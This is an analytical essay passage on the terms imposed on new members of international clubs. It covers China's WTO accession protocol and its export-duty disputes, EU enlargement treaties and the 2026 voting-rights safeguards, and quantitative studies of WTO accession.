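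Gao and colleagues count 1,478 anti-dumping investigations of Chinese goods between 1995 and 2020, about 23% of the world total. This doesn't show how much section 15 added to the total, since a very large exporter of cheap goods would attract many cases under any rules, and some of these years fall before China joined.

The product-specific safeguard let other WTO members restrict a surge of Chinese imports without finding that they were unfairly priced. Under the normal rules, a country can restrict a surge of imports only if it causes "serious injury" to domestic producers, and the restriction must apply to all suppliers. The safeguard against China required only "market disruption", and the restriction could apply to China alone. If 60 days of consultations produced no agreement, the importing country could act without China's consent. Other members could then restrict the same product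 to stop Chinese exporters from diverting it to their markets. China could retaliate only if the restriction lasted more than two years, or more than three if the imports had risen in absolute terms.

Gao accepts most of the WTO-plus obligations as a way to close gaps in China's legal and economic system, but describes the WTO-minus terms as defensive, or even protectionist. A WTO-plus rule that makes Chinese courts or prices more reliable can benefit Chinese firms as well as foreign ones, while a WTO-minus rule that lets Europe ignore Chinese prices benefits European producers at the expense of Chinese exporters. The distinction is useful, although the investment obligations fit it poorly.

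### The export-duty clause in court

Section 11.3 of China's protocol, a single sentence, requires China to eliminate all taxes on exports except those on 84 listed products and certain customs fees. It led to two of the best-known disputes in WTO law. WTO rules generally forbid export quotas but allow export taxes, and developing countries have resisted attempts to change this because they want control over their natural resources. According to Qin's *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties* (2012), WTO members have asked only a few entrants to give up export taxes, and China's promise is among the broadest.

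The United States, the EU and Mexico brought a case against China over its export taxes and quotas on nine raw materials, including bauxite, magnesium and zinc. China relied on Article XX of the GATT, whose general exceptions to the trade rules include measures necessary to protect health and measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. China argued that mining these materials damaged its environment and depleted its reserves.

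In 2012, the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled that the wording of the protocol did not allow China to use these exceptions to defend its export taxes. Section 11.3 contains its own exceptions, and Article XX is not among them. The two sections before it, on customs fees and internal taxes, refer to the GATT as a whole, but section 11.3 refers only to the GATT article on fees. In an earlier case about publications and films, China could use Article XX because the relevant section of the protocol began by preserving its "right to regulate trade", which section 11.3 does not do. Since the duty to abolish export taxes came only from the protocol, the judges thought it "reasonable to assume" that the parties would have written the exceptions in if they had wanted them.

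China replied that every state has an inherent right to regulate trade for conservation and public health, and that it had not given up that right in the protocol. The Appellate Body agreed that the WTO agreements balance trade against other concerns, but found no specific guidance in them on how to read section 11.3. The complainants pointed out that China could still protect health and resources by other means.

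Legal scholars were mostly critical. Qin (2010), in *The Challenge of Interpreting 'WTO-Plus' Provisions*, had already urged WTO judges to read such clauses in light of the whole system. After the ruling, Qin objected that the judges had made a minor promise by one member stronger than the WTO's basic rules against discrimination, since even those rules are subject to Article XX. Bronckers and Maskus, in *China–Raw Materials*, called it "deplorable" to assume that a state can sign away its right to pursue policies open to other members.

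A second case followed within weeks, when the United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export quotas on rare earths, a group of 17 elements used in electronics, weapons and clean energy. They also challenged its export taxes on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China produced about 97% of the world's rare earths. Between 2005 and 2010 it cut its export quotas by more than half, and world prices rose more than sevenfold.

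This time China made a new argument, which *China–Rare Earths* (Bond and Trachtman, 2016) sets out in detail. By its own terms, the protocol is "an integral part" of the WTO Agreement, which also includes the GATT. China argued that the protocol's promises about trade in goods were therefore part of the GATT and subject to its exceptions. Two of the three panellists disagreed, because on that reading the specific references to the GATT elsewhere in the protocol would have no purpose. The third agreed with China. China appealed against parts of the reasoning but not the finding itself, and the Appellate Body rejected its argument.

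Bond and Trachtman consider China's reading at least plausible. They point out that the protocol contains other provisions that serve no purpose, such as promises to obey GATT rules that would have applied anyway. They also note that nobody has offered a policy reason for letting a country defend an export quota, but not an export tax, on environmental grounds. The panel answered that China had lost only one policy instrument.

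Both panels considered what would happen if the Article XX exceptions did apply to China's export taxes, and both found that the taxes still did not meet the conditions. In the raw materials case, China had restricted foreign buyers without placing similar limits on its own industries, which suggests that it was also trying to give those industries cheap inputs. But the taxes needed an exception only because of the accession clause, section 11.3. Without it, China could have taxed these exports as heavily as it liked, though its quotas would still have been illegal.

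Qin attributes the missing exceptions to China's lack of WTO experience and trade lawyers, rather than to pressure from powerful members. China accepted many loosely worded clauses, and Qin thinks the other members would have had no good reason to refuse if its negotiators had asked for a reference to Article XX. We can't know this, but Ukraine, which joined in 2008, did get an explicit reference to Article XX in its export-tax commitments. So inexperience may explain some of the worse terms that late joiners accept, and later applicants can avoid those terms by studying earlier protocols.

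### The clause that expired in 2016

Section 15(a)(ii) of China's accession protocol let anti-dumping investigators disregard Chinese prices, but this provision was to "expire 15 years after the date of accession". China took this to mean that other members had to use Chinese prices in anti-dumping cases from 11 December 2016. The United States and the EU continued to use similar methods to disregard those prices after that date.

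Both sides could find support in the text. The opening words of section 15(a) also mention a method "not based on a strict comparison" with Chinese prices, but only sub-clause (ii) has a fixed end date. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, an article in a trade law journal, argues that the text contains no promise to treat China automatically as a market economy by the end of 2016. China had a good reply, though. If the opening words alone let investigators ignore Chinese prices, the expiry of sub-clause (ii) changes almost nothing, and it is hard to see why the negotiators would have set a date.

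On 12 December 2016, the day after the deadline, China began cases against the United States and the EU. Only the case against the EU reached a panel, which the WTO set up in April 2017, according to antidumping.vn's *European Union — Measures Related to Price Comparison Methodologies* (2016). The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, supported the EU and called the case the "most serious litigation matter" his country had at the WTO.

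In June 2019, China asked the panel to suspend its work. It did not ask the panel to resume within the year the rules allow, so the panel's authority lapsed on 15 June 2020. The news site Jagonews24 reported that China had lost an interim ruling. Gao treats this reported loss as one possible reason for the suspension. Another is that the United States had suspended an intellectual property case against China. China gave no official reason.

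As of 2026, the key sub-clause has been out of force for almost ten years, but China's challenge lapsed without a ruling on what other members had to do differently once it expired. A lapsed panel can't resume, so China would need to start a new case to get a ruling. The US trade office's page on the dispute, USTR's *European Union*, still describes it as pending. The subsidy clause, section 15(b), has no end date and still applies.

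A time limit in accession terms does not guarantee that a harsh condition will be temporary. In China's case, the existing members ran the anti-dumping investigations and had a strong interest in reading the limit narrowly. They could keep their methods while China spent years in litigation.

### One class of member or two

China's accession documents did little to address some members' warning against creating two classes of member. The protocol and the working party's report run to hundreds of pages, but Qin found no explanation in them of why China needed extra rules of conduct. The report mentions the size, rapid growth and transitional nature of China's economy, but only as reasons to limit China's use of the exemptions for developing countries.

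Qin objects mainly that the rule of law requires general rules, while China's special rules apply to one named country. Other WTO rules that treat members differently apply to any country that meets the conditions. For example, developing countries have extra time to comply with certain agreements, and some agreements bind only the countries that sign them. Qin thinks members wanted the special rules because China mattered so much to world trade, and questions whether the WTO should give its members heavier duties as they become more important.

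There is also the practical objection that WTO members bargained over rules of conduct for China as if they were tariffs, with each side trading concessions. Members can renegotiate tariffs fairly easily, but they can change rules only through a very difficult amendment procedure, so the results may last indefinitely. The translation duty and the export-tax clause both support this criticism.

*The WTO-Plus Obligations*, a chapter in a WTO volume on accessions, defends imposing extra obligations on new members. It argues that obligations differ because each accession is negotiated separately, and that new members can't expect the same terms as earlier ones because WTO law keeps developing. It also argues that the extra obligations fill gaps in the rules and strengthen the system. It concludes that they neither discriminate nor create two classes of member.

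The first of these arguments supports much of the critics' case, because if each entrant has its own rules, there are more than two classes. The argument from legal development is unconvincing because the members did not intend China's obligations as a new standard that they would later accept themselves. In a non-binding statement, the working party's report describes the commitments as "solely those of China" and adds that they would not affect other members' obligations or future negotiations. The chapter's argument about gaps in the rules is stronger, since the WTO had no standard way to admit a large economy that was only partly run by markets.

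Qin would allow special rules in exceptional cases, provided the members explain their reasons in writing and state how each rule relates to the general agreements. If an applicant volunteers for duties in areas the WTO doesn't cover, such as investment, Qin suggests recording them separately and letting other members enforce them only with the applicant's consent. This would protect a weak applicant but be less useful to a government that wants other countries to be able to punish its successors for abandoning a reform.

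### Whether China wanted to be bound

Some of China's leaders may have welcomed the accession terms because they could use promises to foreigners to overcome resistance to reform from ministries, provinces and state-owned firms. Gao and colleagues write that China treated accession as "an opportunity to promote domestic reform". The central government revised or repealed more than 2,300 laws and regulations, and local governments went through more than 190,000 local measures.

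The dates partly support this. The Communist Party adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy" in 1992, and China added it to its constitution the following year, long before it signed the protocol. So the members did not impose the general direction of reform. But the early start also weakens the argument, because a government that is already reforming can continue without a treaty. The claim that China wanted outside commitments needs evidence that its leaders feared a reversal or couldn't overcome opponents at home. The account by Gao and colleagues appeared more than twenty years later and is sympathetic to the Chinese government, which has good reason to describe demanding terms as its own choice.

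A Chinese reformer would have wanted some of these clauses. The duty to annul local rules that conflict with WTO law gave the central government a reason to overrule the provinces, and the complaints system would help it find out where they were disobeying. The commitments on prices and state-owned firms would make it harder for a later government to return to planning. It is much harder to see what a reformer would gain from a safeguard aimed only at Chinese goods, or from a clause that let Europe ignore Chinese prices in anti-dumping cases. China's later behaviour fits this division. Its first ambassador to the WTO, Sun Zhenyu, complained that the yearly reviews were discriminatory, and China brought a WTO case over the anti-dumping clause on the first day it could. In the rare earths case, it called its export-tax obligations "uniquely onerous".

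In November 1999 China signed a bilateral agreement with the United States that included proposed language for the protocol. According to Qin, this language appears almost word for word in the final protocol. One existing member therefore had a large part in drafting rules that the whole membership later adopted. This is good evidence of American influence, but it doesn't show how badly China needed the deal. China could have signed the same text because it had no acceptable alternative or because it liked most of the terms.

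The protocol doesn't record what each side would have got without an agreement. China would not have suddenly lost all its export markets, because most of its trading partners already gave it most-favoured-nation tariffs under bilateral agreements. Gao considers the tariff benefits of membership greatly exaggerated for this reason. In this view, the main direct gains were access to the WTO's courts and a part in making its rules. If this is right, China's weak position explains less of why it accepted the terms than the protocol alone would suggest, and its leaders' own aims explain more.

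The protocol also omits demands that members made and then dropped, so it could understate the pressure on China as easily as exaggerate it. Drafts and private minutes from the talks would be better evidence, because they would show which clauses the Chinese negotiators resisted and what they got in return for accepting them.

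## What EU accession treaties ask of new members

The EU seldom needs to write special rules of conduct for a new member, as WTO members did for China, because every applicant must take over the whole acquis. Mazur (2024), in *On the Verge of the Next EU Enlargement. Accession Legal Framework*, points out that a new member has the same legal rights and duties as the oldest one. The EU has no special status for founders and no associate membership.

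However, an applicant can ask to delay applying an expensive rule for some years, and the existing members can ask to withhold a benefit for some years. They record these exceptions in an Act of Accession, which forms part of the treaty. Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union is the legal basis for enlargement. It allows "adjustments" to the founding treaties when a country joins, but does not define how far these may go.

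### Fishing rules agreed as the talks opened

Because the acquis is not negotiable, existing members can settle a question in their own favour by legislating before the applicant joins. On 30 June 1970, the day the European Community opened entry talks with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, its six members agreed in principle on a common fisheries policy. They adopted the regulations that October. The central rule gave boats from any member state equal access to the fishing waters of all the others, in principle right up to the shore.

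The four applicants had much richer fishing grounds than the Six. As members, they would have had a good chance of blocking the rule, but as applicants they could only ask for exceptions. They got one that lasted until the end of 1982. It let a country reserve waters within six miles of its coast, or twelve miles in some areas, mainly for boats that already fished there.

The Commission had already been working on the policy for several years, but the Six hurried to adopt it because, if they had waited until 1973, they would have had to agree it with the new members. This resembles the models in which a few founders fix the rules first, but equal access did little to deepen cooperation. It mainly gave the Six a larger share of other countries' fish.

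Con O'Neill, the diplomat who led the British officials in the talks, later called fishing "economic peanuts, but political dynamite", but Britain still joined. In Norway, where coastal communities depended on fishing, 53.5% of voters rejected membership in September 1972. Farming and sovereignty also mattered, so fishing alone may not have decided the vote. But Norway could refuse the terms because it could live reasonably well outside the Community.

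### The price of joining in 2004

Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004: Cyprus, Malta and eight formerly communist states. They had to apply nearly all EU law at once, but some of the main benefits came later.

Existing EU members could restrict workers from the eight formerly communist states for up to seven years after accession. Each could keep its own restrictions for the first two years and extend them for three more by notifying the Commission. It could keep them for the final two years only if its labour market faced serious disturbance or the threat of it. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets immediately, while Germany and Austria used all seven years. The new members could restrict workers from any country that restricted theirs, but this had less effect because fewer people wanted to move in that direction for work.

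Greece, Spain and Portugal had accepted similar seven-year limits in the 1980s. *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (Subotić, 2026) attributes the 2004 limits to domestic politics in existing member states, where people feared a sudden inflow of workers from poorer countries.

The EU also phased in its direct payments to farmers over ten years. New members could top these up with national money, within limits.

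| Year | EU payment, as a share of the full rate | Maximum with national top-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25% | 55% |
| 2005 | 30% | 60% |
| 2006 | 35% | 65% |
| 2007 | 40% | 70% |
| 2008 | 50% | 80% |
| 2009 | 60% | 90% |
| 2010 | 70% | 100% |
| 2011 | 80% | 100% |
| 2012 | 90% | 100% |
| 2013 | 100% | 100% |

On this schedule, a farm entitled to €1,000 a year at the full rate would get €4,800 from the EU over the first nine years instead of €9,000. Its government could raise the total to €7,200, mostly with its own money. The Commission argued that full payments from the start would discourage small, inefficient farms from modernising. Full payments would also have cost the existing members a lot of money. The new members owed their full contributions to the EU budget from the day they joined, though the EU promised temporary compensation to any country whose budget balance would otherwise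 have worsened.

The treaty also contained three safeguard clauses. One dealt with economic difficulties in a sector or region, and both old and new members could use it. The other two applied only to new members that failed to keep their commitments on the internal market or on justice and home affairs. The Commission could act under these two on its own initiative or at a member's request. It didn't need a vote in the Council, so a new member could not rely on a friendly government to block action.

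The Commission had three years after accession to trigger these clauses, but any measures it took could continue until the new member fixed the problem. The treaty didn't specify what the measures would be. Subotić thinks this made the clauses less of a deterrent, although a government might fear an unknown penalty more than a small known one.

Later entrants accepted the same clauses and more. The treaty with Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, let the members postpone either country's entry by a year. In December 2006, days before Bulgaria joined, the Commission used the internal-market clause to keep Bulgarian aircraft out of the single aviation market on safety grounds. Croatia, which joined in 2013, had to privatise its shipyards, cut their capacity and give them no new rescue aid for at least ten years after privatisation. If Croatia broke these conditions, the Commission could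 order it to recover the aid with compound interest. Like China's obligations, these bind one named country, but they are much narrower.

### Exceptions the candidates won

Candidates also got transition periods they had asked for. Several of the 2004 entrants could restrict foreign purchases of farmland for seven years, and Poland could for twelve. Their voters worried that richer Western Europeans would buy up the countryside, much as voters in Germany and Austria worried about cheap labour. Malta got a permanent right to limit second-home purchases by people who had not lived there long enough.

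Most of the other exceptions concerned expensive public works or fragile industries. Poland had until 2015 to build all the sewage treatment plants that EU law required. Estonia could open its electricity market slowly, because it generated most of its power from oil shale and feared for the industry.

The existing members had little reason to refuse these exceptions. A late sewage plant in Poland cost Germany very little, but Poland would have struggled to pay for one by 2004. The candidates did much worse on questions where the existing members had money or jobs at stake. Counting the exceptions each side won would therefore make the bargain look more equal than it was.

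### Whether unequal dependence explains the terms

The political scientists Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Anna Vachudova explained these terms in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (2003). They argued that the side that gains more from an agreement and has worse alternatives makes more of the concessions. The candidates needed access to the EU's markets and money, and their combined economy was about 5% the size of the EU's. No single candidate could do the EU much harm by refusing to join. Moravcsik and Vachudova found the same pattern in earlier enlargements, in which applicants gave up one demand after another.

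They thought the candidates conceded a lot because membership was worth a lot. They did not think that joining was a mistake or that the EU had made the candidates worse off. So they agree with Gruber about who has the power, but their argument doesn't depend on the claim that the losers would have preferred a world without the club. They also expected new members to bargain more effectively once inside, as Britain did when it won a rebate on its budget contributions.

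The financial terms fit their argument well. The EU set aside about €41 billion, at 1999 prices, for the ten entrants for 2004–2006, and capped regional aid at 4% of a recipient's national income. At the final summit, in Copenhagen in December 2002, Poland held out for more and got €1 billion, but this was mostly regional aid the EU had already offered and now agreed to pay earlier and with fewer conditions. Poland was by far the largest candidate, and Germany especially wanted it in, so Poland probably had more leverage than any of the others.

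By comparison, Austria, Finland and Sweden were rich when they joined in 1995 and already had access to the single market through a separate agreement, so staying out was a realistic option. Sweden got a permanent exemption from the EU's ban on snus, an oral tobacco. The EU created a new category of regional aid for the thinly populated north of Finland and Sweden, and no existing member restricted workers from the three countries. These terms fit Moravcsik and Vachudova's argument. However, existing members had less reason to fear that rich countries would send many migrants or make large claims on the budget, so they might have offered good terms even if the three had been desperate to join.

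The argument fits the voting terms less well. Under the rules that applied from November 2004, Poland had 27 votes in the Council and Germany 29, although Germany had more than twice as many people. Every entrant, including Malta, got a veto over taxation, foreign policy and further enlargement. If the candidates were so weak, the existing members could presumably have asked them to accept fewer votes or no veto for the first few years, but they asked for long delays in farm payments instead.

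The most likely reason is that the EU treated equal membership as fixed, so the two sides never bargained over it. Norms may also explain why the EU admitted these countries even though some members expected to lose money. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig has argued that members opposed to enlargement couldn't openly refuse, because they had long promised that any European democracy could join. On this view, shared principles helped the candidates get in and protected their votes, while the financial terms reflected how unequally the two sides depended on each other. By 2026, existing members were reconsidering whether new members should have full voting rights from the start.

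### The 2026 proposals on voting rights

In June 2026, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg (all the EU's founders except Italy) circulated an informal paper on future accession treaties. The five countries warned that "a copy-paste of previous accession treaties will not suffice", according to European Western Balkans, a news site that saw the paper. They proposed a binding ban on "regression" from EU values, and a safeguard clause on the rule of law, democracy and media freedom that would last longer than three years.

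The five governments also wanted an "in-depth discussion" of temporary limits on new members' votes in areas that require unanimity, such as foreign policy, the long-term budget and parts of enlargement. These limits would apply however well a new member behaved. The proposal was more tentative than the rest of the paper. CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026) reports that by July some other governments were arguing that suspending votes or funds would undermine the equality of member states, while longer labour-market restrictions had wider support.

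The Commission published its own plan, the communication *Preparing for a wider Union*, on 6 October. It proposed a longer period for triggering the existing kinds of safeguard and a new "institutional safeguard" against "serious backsliding", according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). During the first 15 years of membership, the other members could suspend a new member's votes in the Council in the most serious cases, according to Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026).

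So the Commission moved from automatic limits towards a penalty for bad conduct, but made the period five times as long as in earlier treaties. The same plan would "significantly limit" Ukraine's farm support and its access to EU markets for sensitive farm products. In 2004, existing members also limited what new members' farmers could get.

The communication was not legally binding, and the member governments would settle the details. At the end of October their ambassadors discussed whether it was a "credible basis" for Montenegro's treaty. By then the Commission had drafted legal texts for the clauses in an informal document, described in The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). Governments disagreed about the 15 years and the suspension of votes, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards with Montenegro* (2026). In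 November the ambassadors broadly backed ten years instead of 15.

On 7 December, EU governments were close to agreeing on a mechanism that would let them suspend a new member's voting rights for serious violations of EU rules and values. Montenegro's treaty would set the precedent, according to Euronews' *L'UE sur le point de s'entendre sur un mécanisme de suspension* (2026).

### Why the new clauses apply only to newcomers

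The EU can already suspend any member's votes under Article 7 of its treaty. All the other governments must first agree that the country is in serious and persistent breach of EU values, and the Council can then suspend its rights by a qualified majority. A government under scrutiny therefore needs just one ally to protect it, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other. Mazur notes that the EU has never used Article 7 to suspend a member's rights.

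| | Safeguards for new members in the 2004–2013 treaties | Article 7 | Proposed institutional safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | New members | All members | New members |
| Trigger | Broken commitments on the internal market or justice | Serious and persistent breach of EU values | Serious backsliding after entry |
| Period for triggering it | First three years | Unlimited | First 15 years in the October proposal; ten years in November |
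| Possible penalty | Unspecified measures | Loss of votes and other rights | Loss of votes in the Council |

The most obvious solution would be to make Article 7 easier to use against any member. But every government would have to consent to that change in the EU's treaties, including those that might become targets. A candidate's accession treaty also needs unanimous approval, but the candidate wants to join and has little choice about the terms. This is probably the main reason the stricter rules would bind Montenegro but not Hungary.

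In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, the legal scholar Spieker (2026) describes the proposal as an Article 7 procedure for latecomers "at a discount", with a much broader scope and much lower thresholds. Spieker doubts that such a clause counts as an "adjustment" under Article 49, and argues that it violates the equality of member states and the underlying equality of EU citizens.

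Subotić defends strong safeguards and notes that EU law has long tolerated temporary differences between old and new members, such as the labour limits and the rules for Croatia's shipyards. But those differences delayed a benefit or regulated an industry, whereas a country without a vote in the Council would have to obey new laws that its government had no formal part in making. In another respect the new clause is milder than the labour limits, because it should never affect a country that respects EU values, while the labour limits restricted Polish workers who had done nothing wrong. Spieker's objection on equality still holds, since Hungary and Montenegro could commit the same breach and face different procedures.

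When presenting the plan, the EU's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said that new members must meet very high standards on the rule of law to join, and that the EU must be sure they never fall below them afterwards. Federalna's *Spajić pozdravio prijedlog Evropske komisije* (2026) reports that she called this a lesson from past experience and a matter of self-protection, and said the Commission did not want second-class membership. The concern about standards falling after accession is reasonable, because the EU can stop an applicant's progress during the talks if its courts lose their independence, but loses most of this leverage once the country joins. This explains why the EU needs a stronger safeguard, but not why existing members should be exempt from it.

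Domestic politics may also explain the safeguards. France, for example, must ratify an accession treaty by referendum or by a three-fifths majority in parliament. Subotić cites a 2025 EU survey in which 52% of citizens supported further enlargement, but majorities in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium opposed it. Three of these countries signed the June paper, which said that better treaties were needed to keep public support and secure ratification. If this is sincere, strong members insist on the safeguards mainly because some of them could not otherwise admit anyone, and less because they have the power to do so.

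Some people on the candidates' side had already reached a similar conclusion. In 2021, Subotić and colleagues at think tanks in Belgrade and Brussels proposed temporarily limiting new members' vetoes. They feared that countries which had met every condition would otherwise have to wait for the EU to reform itself. A candidate could well be better off joining with a weaker vote for a few years than spending many more years outside without one.

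Montenegro's leaders have reacted differently to the Commission's plan. In October the prime minister, Milojko Spajić, welcomed it because it did not abolish or limit new members' vetoes. He credited this to his government's diplomacy and said Montenegro did not fear safeguards because it stood behind its reforms. Montenegro may have had some influence, but several existing members also opposed automatic limits, so the Commission had reason to drop them anyway. The veto is also less secure than he suggested, because a country can't block decisions while the Council has suspended its voting rights.

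Montenegro's president was more critical, warning in December that limits on voting could "open Pandora's box", according to Euronews' *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says* (2026). In July, the country's ambassador had asked for objective criteria, as the title of Euronews' *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026) indicates. The criteria are the most dangerous feature of such a clause, because if they are vague and the threshold for suspension is low, other governments could threaten to use it in disputes that have little to do with democracy. A new member might then vote more cautiously for ten years even if nobody triggered the clause.

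Spajić's welcome is weak evidence of what Montenegro would have chosen freely, since it could not negotiate the safeguards. Montenegro has only about 620,000 people, so its vote will rarely decide anything in the Council. The clause matters more to the existing members as a model for Ukraine, which would be one of the EU's largest members. By starting with Montenegro, the EU can set the precedent with a candidate that has very little power to resist.

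## Statistical studies of who pays more to enter the WTO

EU candidates that join together sign much the same treaty, but each WTO applicant negotiates its own terms, which vary widely. Mongolia made 17 accession-specific commitments when it joined in 1997, while Russia made 163 in 2012, according to WTO figures in *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024). By 2024, 38 economies had joined under Article XII, enough for researchers to look for patterns in what applicants conceded and how long they waited.

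### Why a large market becomes a liability

Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, compared how far 18 recent entrants had to open their markets for each product, using a customs classification that distinguishes several thousand kinds of goods. After controlling for the protection each country gave a product before joining, and for many national characteristics, Pelc found that entrants with more valuable markets conceded more.

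In an ordinary round of trade talks, a large market gives a country bargaining power, because others want to sell there and must offer better access to their own markets in return. A country joining the WTO, however, gets the tariffs that members already give one another and can't bargain for lower ones, so *WTO Accession Economic Impacts on Agriculture*, a set of slides by the regional programme CAREC, calls the process "largely a one-way negotiation". The applicant's reward is more or less fixed, but members gain more from pressing an applicant with a larger market.

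Suppose a particular tariff cut would earn members' exporters 2 units in a small applicant's market and 50 in a large one. If negotiating the cut takes time and political effort worth 5 units to a member, no member will press the small applicant for it, but several may press the large one, which gets nothing extra for agreeing.

This result doesn't fit well with the simple bargaining model, in which an outsider gets better terms if its refusal to join hurts the members. Members lose more sales when a large country stays out, so the model predicts that a large country will concede less. A likely reason it doesn't is that each member bargains for itself. All the members lose if the talks collapse, but when one wins a concession on tractors, its own tractor makers gain most. Each member can therefore hold out for its own exporters and rely on the others to prevent a collapse.

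Income also affects the terms of accession. Pelc finds that middle-income countries get the harshest terms and have to adjust their trade policies most, while members restrain their demands on the poorest applicants and the richest have the expertise to negotiate good terms. Brotto and colleagues cite research that also suggests expertise helps, because applicants with more capable bureaucracies had shorter and easier accessions.

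The weak point of Pelc's study is that it covers only 18 entrants. It includes a great many products, but all of one country's products share the same negotiators, foreign policy and year of entry, so they are not thousands of separate tests of a claim about countries. This problem affects the finding on income most, because that finding divides the 18 countries into poor, middle-income and rich.

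### Which members join the working party

Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, instead studies which incumbents joined each applicant's working party, for accessions since 1968. Neumayer calls accession "essentially power- rather than rule-based" and argues that incumbents join working parties to have the option of delaying the applicant or extracting concessions from it.

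Neumayer tests whether three kinds of trade interest affect which members join an applicant's working party. He expects a member to be more likely to join if its trade with the applicant makes up a large share of its income, unless the two already have a preferential trade agreement. He expects the same if the member sells similar products to the same countries as the applicant. He expects a member to be less likely to join if both have trade agreements with the same large economies, because the applicant already competes with it there on equal terms.

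These interests lead members to want different things. A country that sells machinery to the applicant wants lower tariffs soon, and the applicant can win its support by cutting them. A country that competes with the applicant in selling shirts to Europe may want the applicant kept out for another few years. The applicant has little to offer that country, because no concession on shirts in the applicant's own market would reduce the competition in Europe.

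The main difficulty is that joining a working party doesn't reveal a member's motive. A government may join to obstruct, to help a friend or just to find out what is going on. Neumayer's method is also least useful for studying the most important members. According to Brotto and colleagues, Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States have joined every working party, so there is no variation in their choices to explain.

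The size of working parties fits Pelc's result well. Under the WTO they have ranged from 17 to 62 members, and applicants with larger economies tend to face larger parties. More members means more bilateral talks, and so more concessions. An applicant with a large market therefore probably makes more concessions both because each member asks for more and because it has to negotiate with more of them.

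### Political ties and the speed of entry

Davis and Wilf study how long countries take to apply and join, rather than the terms of entry. They use a duration model, which estimates how likely a country is to apply in a given year if it has not already applied. The model counts years from 1948 or from independence, and its broadest version covers 144 countries up to 2014, of which 137 applied. They run a similar model of the time from application to entry for 80 countries that had to negotiate, 62 of which had joined by 2014.

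They measure political closeness by how democratic a country is, how many members are its allies, and how often it votes with the United States in the UN General Assembly. In their fullest model of applications, each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 raises the yearly rate of applying by about 6%, and so does each extra ally among the members. Each extra point of voting similarity, on a scale from −100 to 100, raises the rate by 1.3%.

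Each point on the voting score multiplies the yearly rate of applying by only 1.013, but countries can differ by many points. Bulgaria scored about −44 in the early 1980s, while Bolivia averaged about −6 over the Cold War decades. A gap of 38 points makes the yearly rate about 64% higher.

Voting also predicts how quickly applicants finish the talks. The same 38-point gap raises the yearly rate of completion by about half. Democracy has a smaller and less certain effect, and alliances have no clear effect, partly because many allies joined as founders or former colonies and never had to negotiate. Larger economies apply sooner, but size has no clear effect on how long they take to get in. Neither openness to trade nor dependence on trade with members has a consistent effect on either outcome.

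Two communist applicants show how this could work. In the late 1950s the United States thought Poland might break with Moscow and began giving it aid and better trade terms. Poland applied to the GATT in 1959 and joined in 1967 without giving up central planning. Instead of making the usual tariff commitments, it promised to import more from members each year and accepted a yearly review. Bulgaria was closer to the Soviet Union. It applied only in 1986, and its working party did not meet until 1990.

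Japan got even more help. When it sought to join in the 1950s, the United States lobbied other members and offered them better access to the American market if they made concessions to Japan. Japan entered in 1955 with few concessions of its own. But even with American support, it did not get equal terms from everyone, because some members admitted it only on condition that they could deny it most-favoured-nation treatment, and they did so for several years.

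The study's main weakness is that voting with the United States is correlated with many other traits. Countries that do so may have legal systems and economies closer to those of existing members, and so have less to negotiate. Davis and Wilf control for income, size and several measures of trade, and they get similar results with other measures of alignment. But because foreign policies weren't randomly assigned, these checks can't rule out other explanations. Davis and Wilf also control for the number of preferential trade partners. They expected countries with many partners to apply later, but found that these countries applied sooner.

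### Former colonies that could join for nothing

GATT Article XXVI, which let former colonies of members join without negotiating, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on accession terms. Davis and Wilf count 78 eligible countries, 64 of which used it. All other countries had to negotiate under Article XXXIII, and the Article XXVI route closed when the WTO replaced the GATT.

Many countries with free entry still waited years to join, so high terms were not the only thing keeping countries out. Among these countries, those politically closer to the members applied sooner, so alignment affects how much governments want to join as well as how members treat them. But as Brotto and colleagues explain, a former colony could be a de facto member, with the benefits of the GATT but no dues and no vote. It therefore lost little by waiting, and its delay is weak evidence of how a country would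 behave if staying out did it serious harm.

Five of the 48 eligible countries in Davis and Wilf's analysis applied only after 1994, too late for the easier terms their colonial history had once allowed. They had to negotiate under the WTO's Article XII instead.

Mauritius and Seychelles illustrate the size of the difference. Both are former British colonies in the Indian Ocean that live partly off tourism. Mauritius entered the GATT under Article XXVI and made no special commitments. Seychelles posed no obvious threat to the world trading system, but it joined the WTO only in 2015, after twenty years of talks in which it answered 1,043 questions, passed 287 laws and made 40 commitments.

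The comparison is less clear-cut for the whole group because more than half of the countries that joined without negotiating were African, and most were poor, while those that negotiated included Japan and Poland. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) finds no trade gains for countries that did little to join, so lighter terms may also have brought smaller benefits.

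### Whether terms have hardened

Nobody disputes that joining has become more demanding. The WTO (2015) calls its terms of entry "increasingly comprehensive" and attributes this to wider rules, more interests at stake and closer scrutiny of applicants. The table shows what each group gave to join. A tariff binding is a promise not to raise a tariff above a stated rate.

| Route | Members | What they gave to join |
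|---|---|---|
| Founders, 1948 | 23 | Tariff cuts exchanged with one another, with broad protection for existing laws |
| GATT Article XXVI | More than 60 | A notification |
| GATT Article XXXIII | More than 40 | Mainly tariff bindings, which developing countries often set at 50% or more |
| WTO Article XII, up to 2000 | 12 in the sample | On average, 554 questions answered, 68 laws passed and 25 commitments |
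| WTO Article XII, after 2000 | 20 in the sample | On average, 1,379 questions answered, 185 laws passed and 51 commitments |

The last two rows use Brotto and colleagues' sample, which leaves out six of the 38 entrants.

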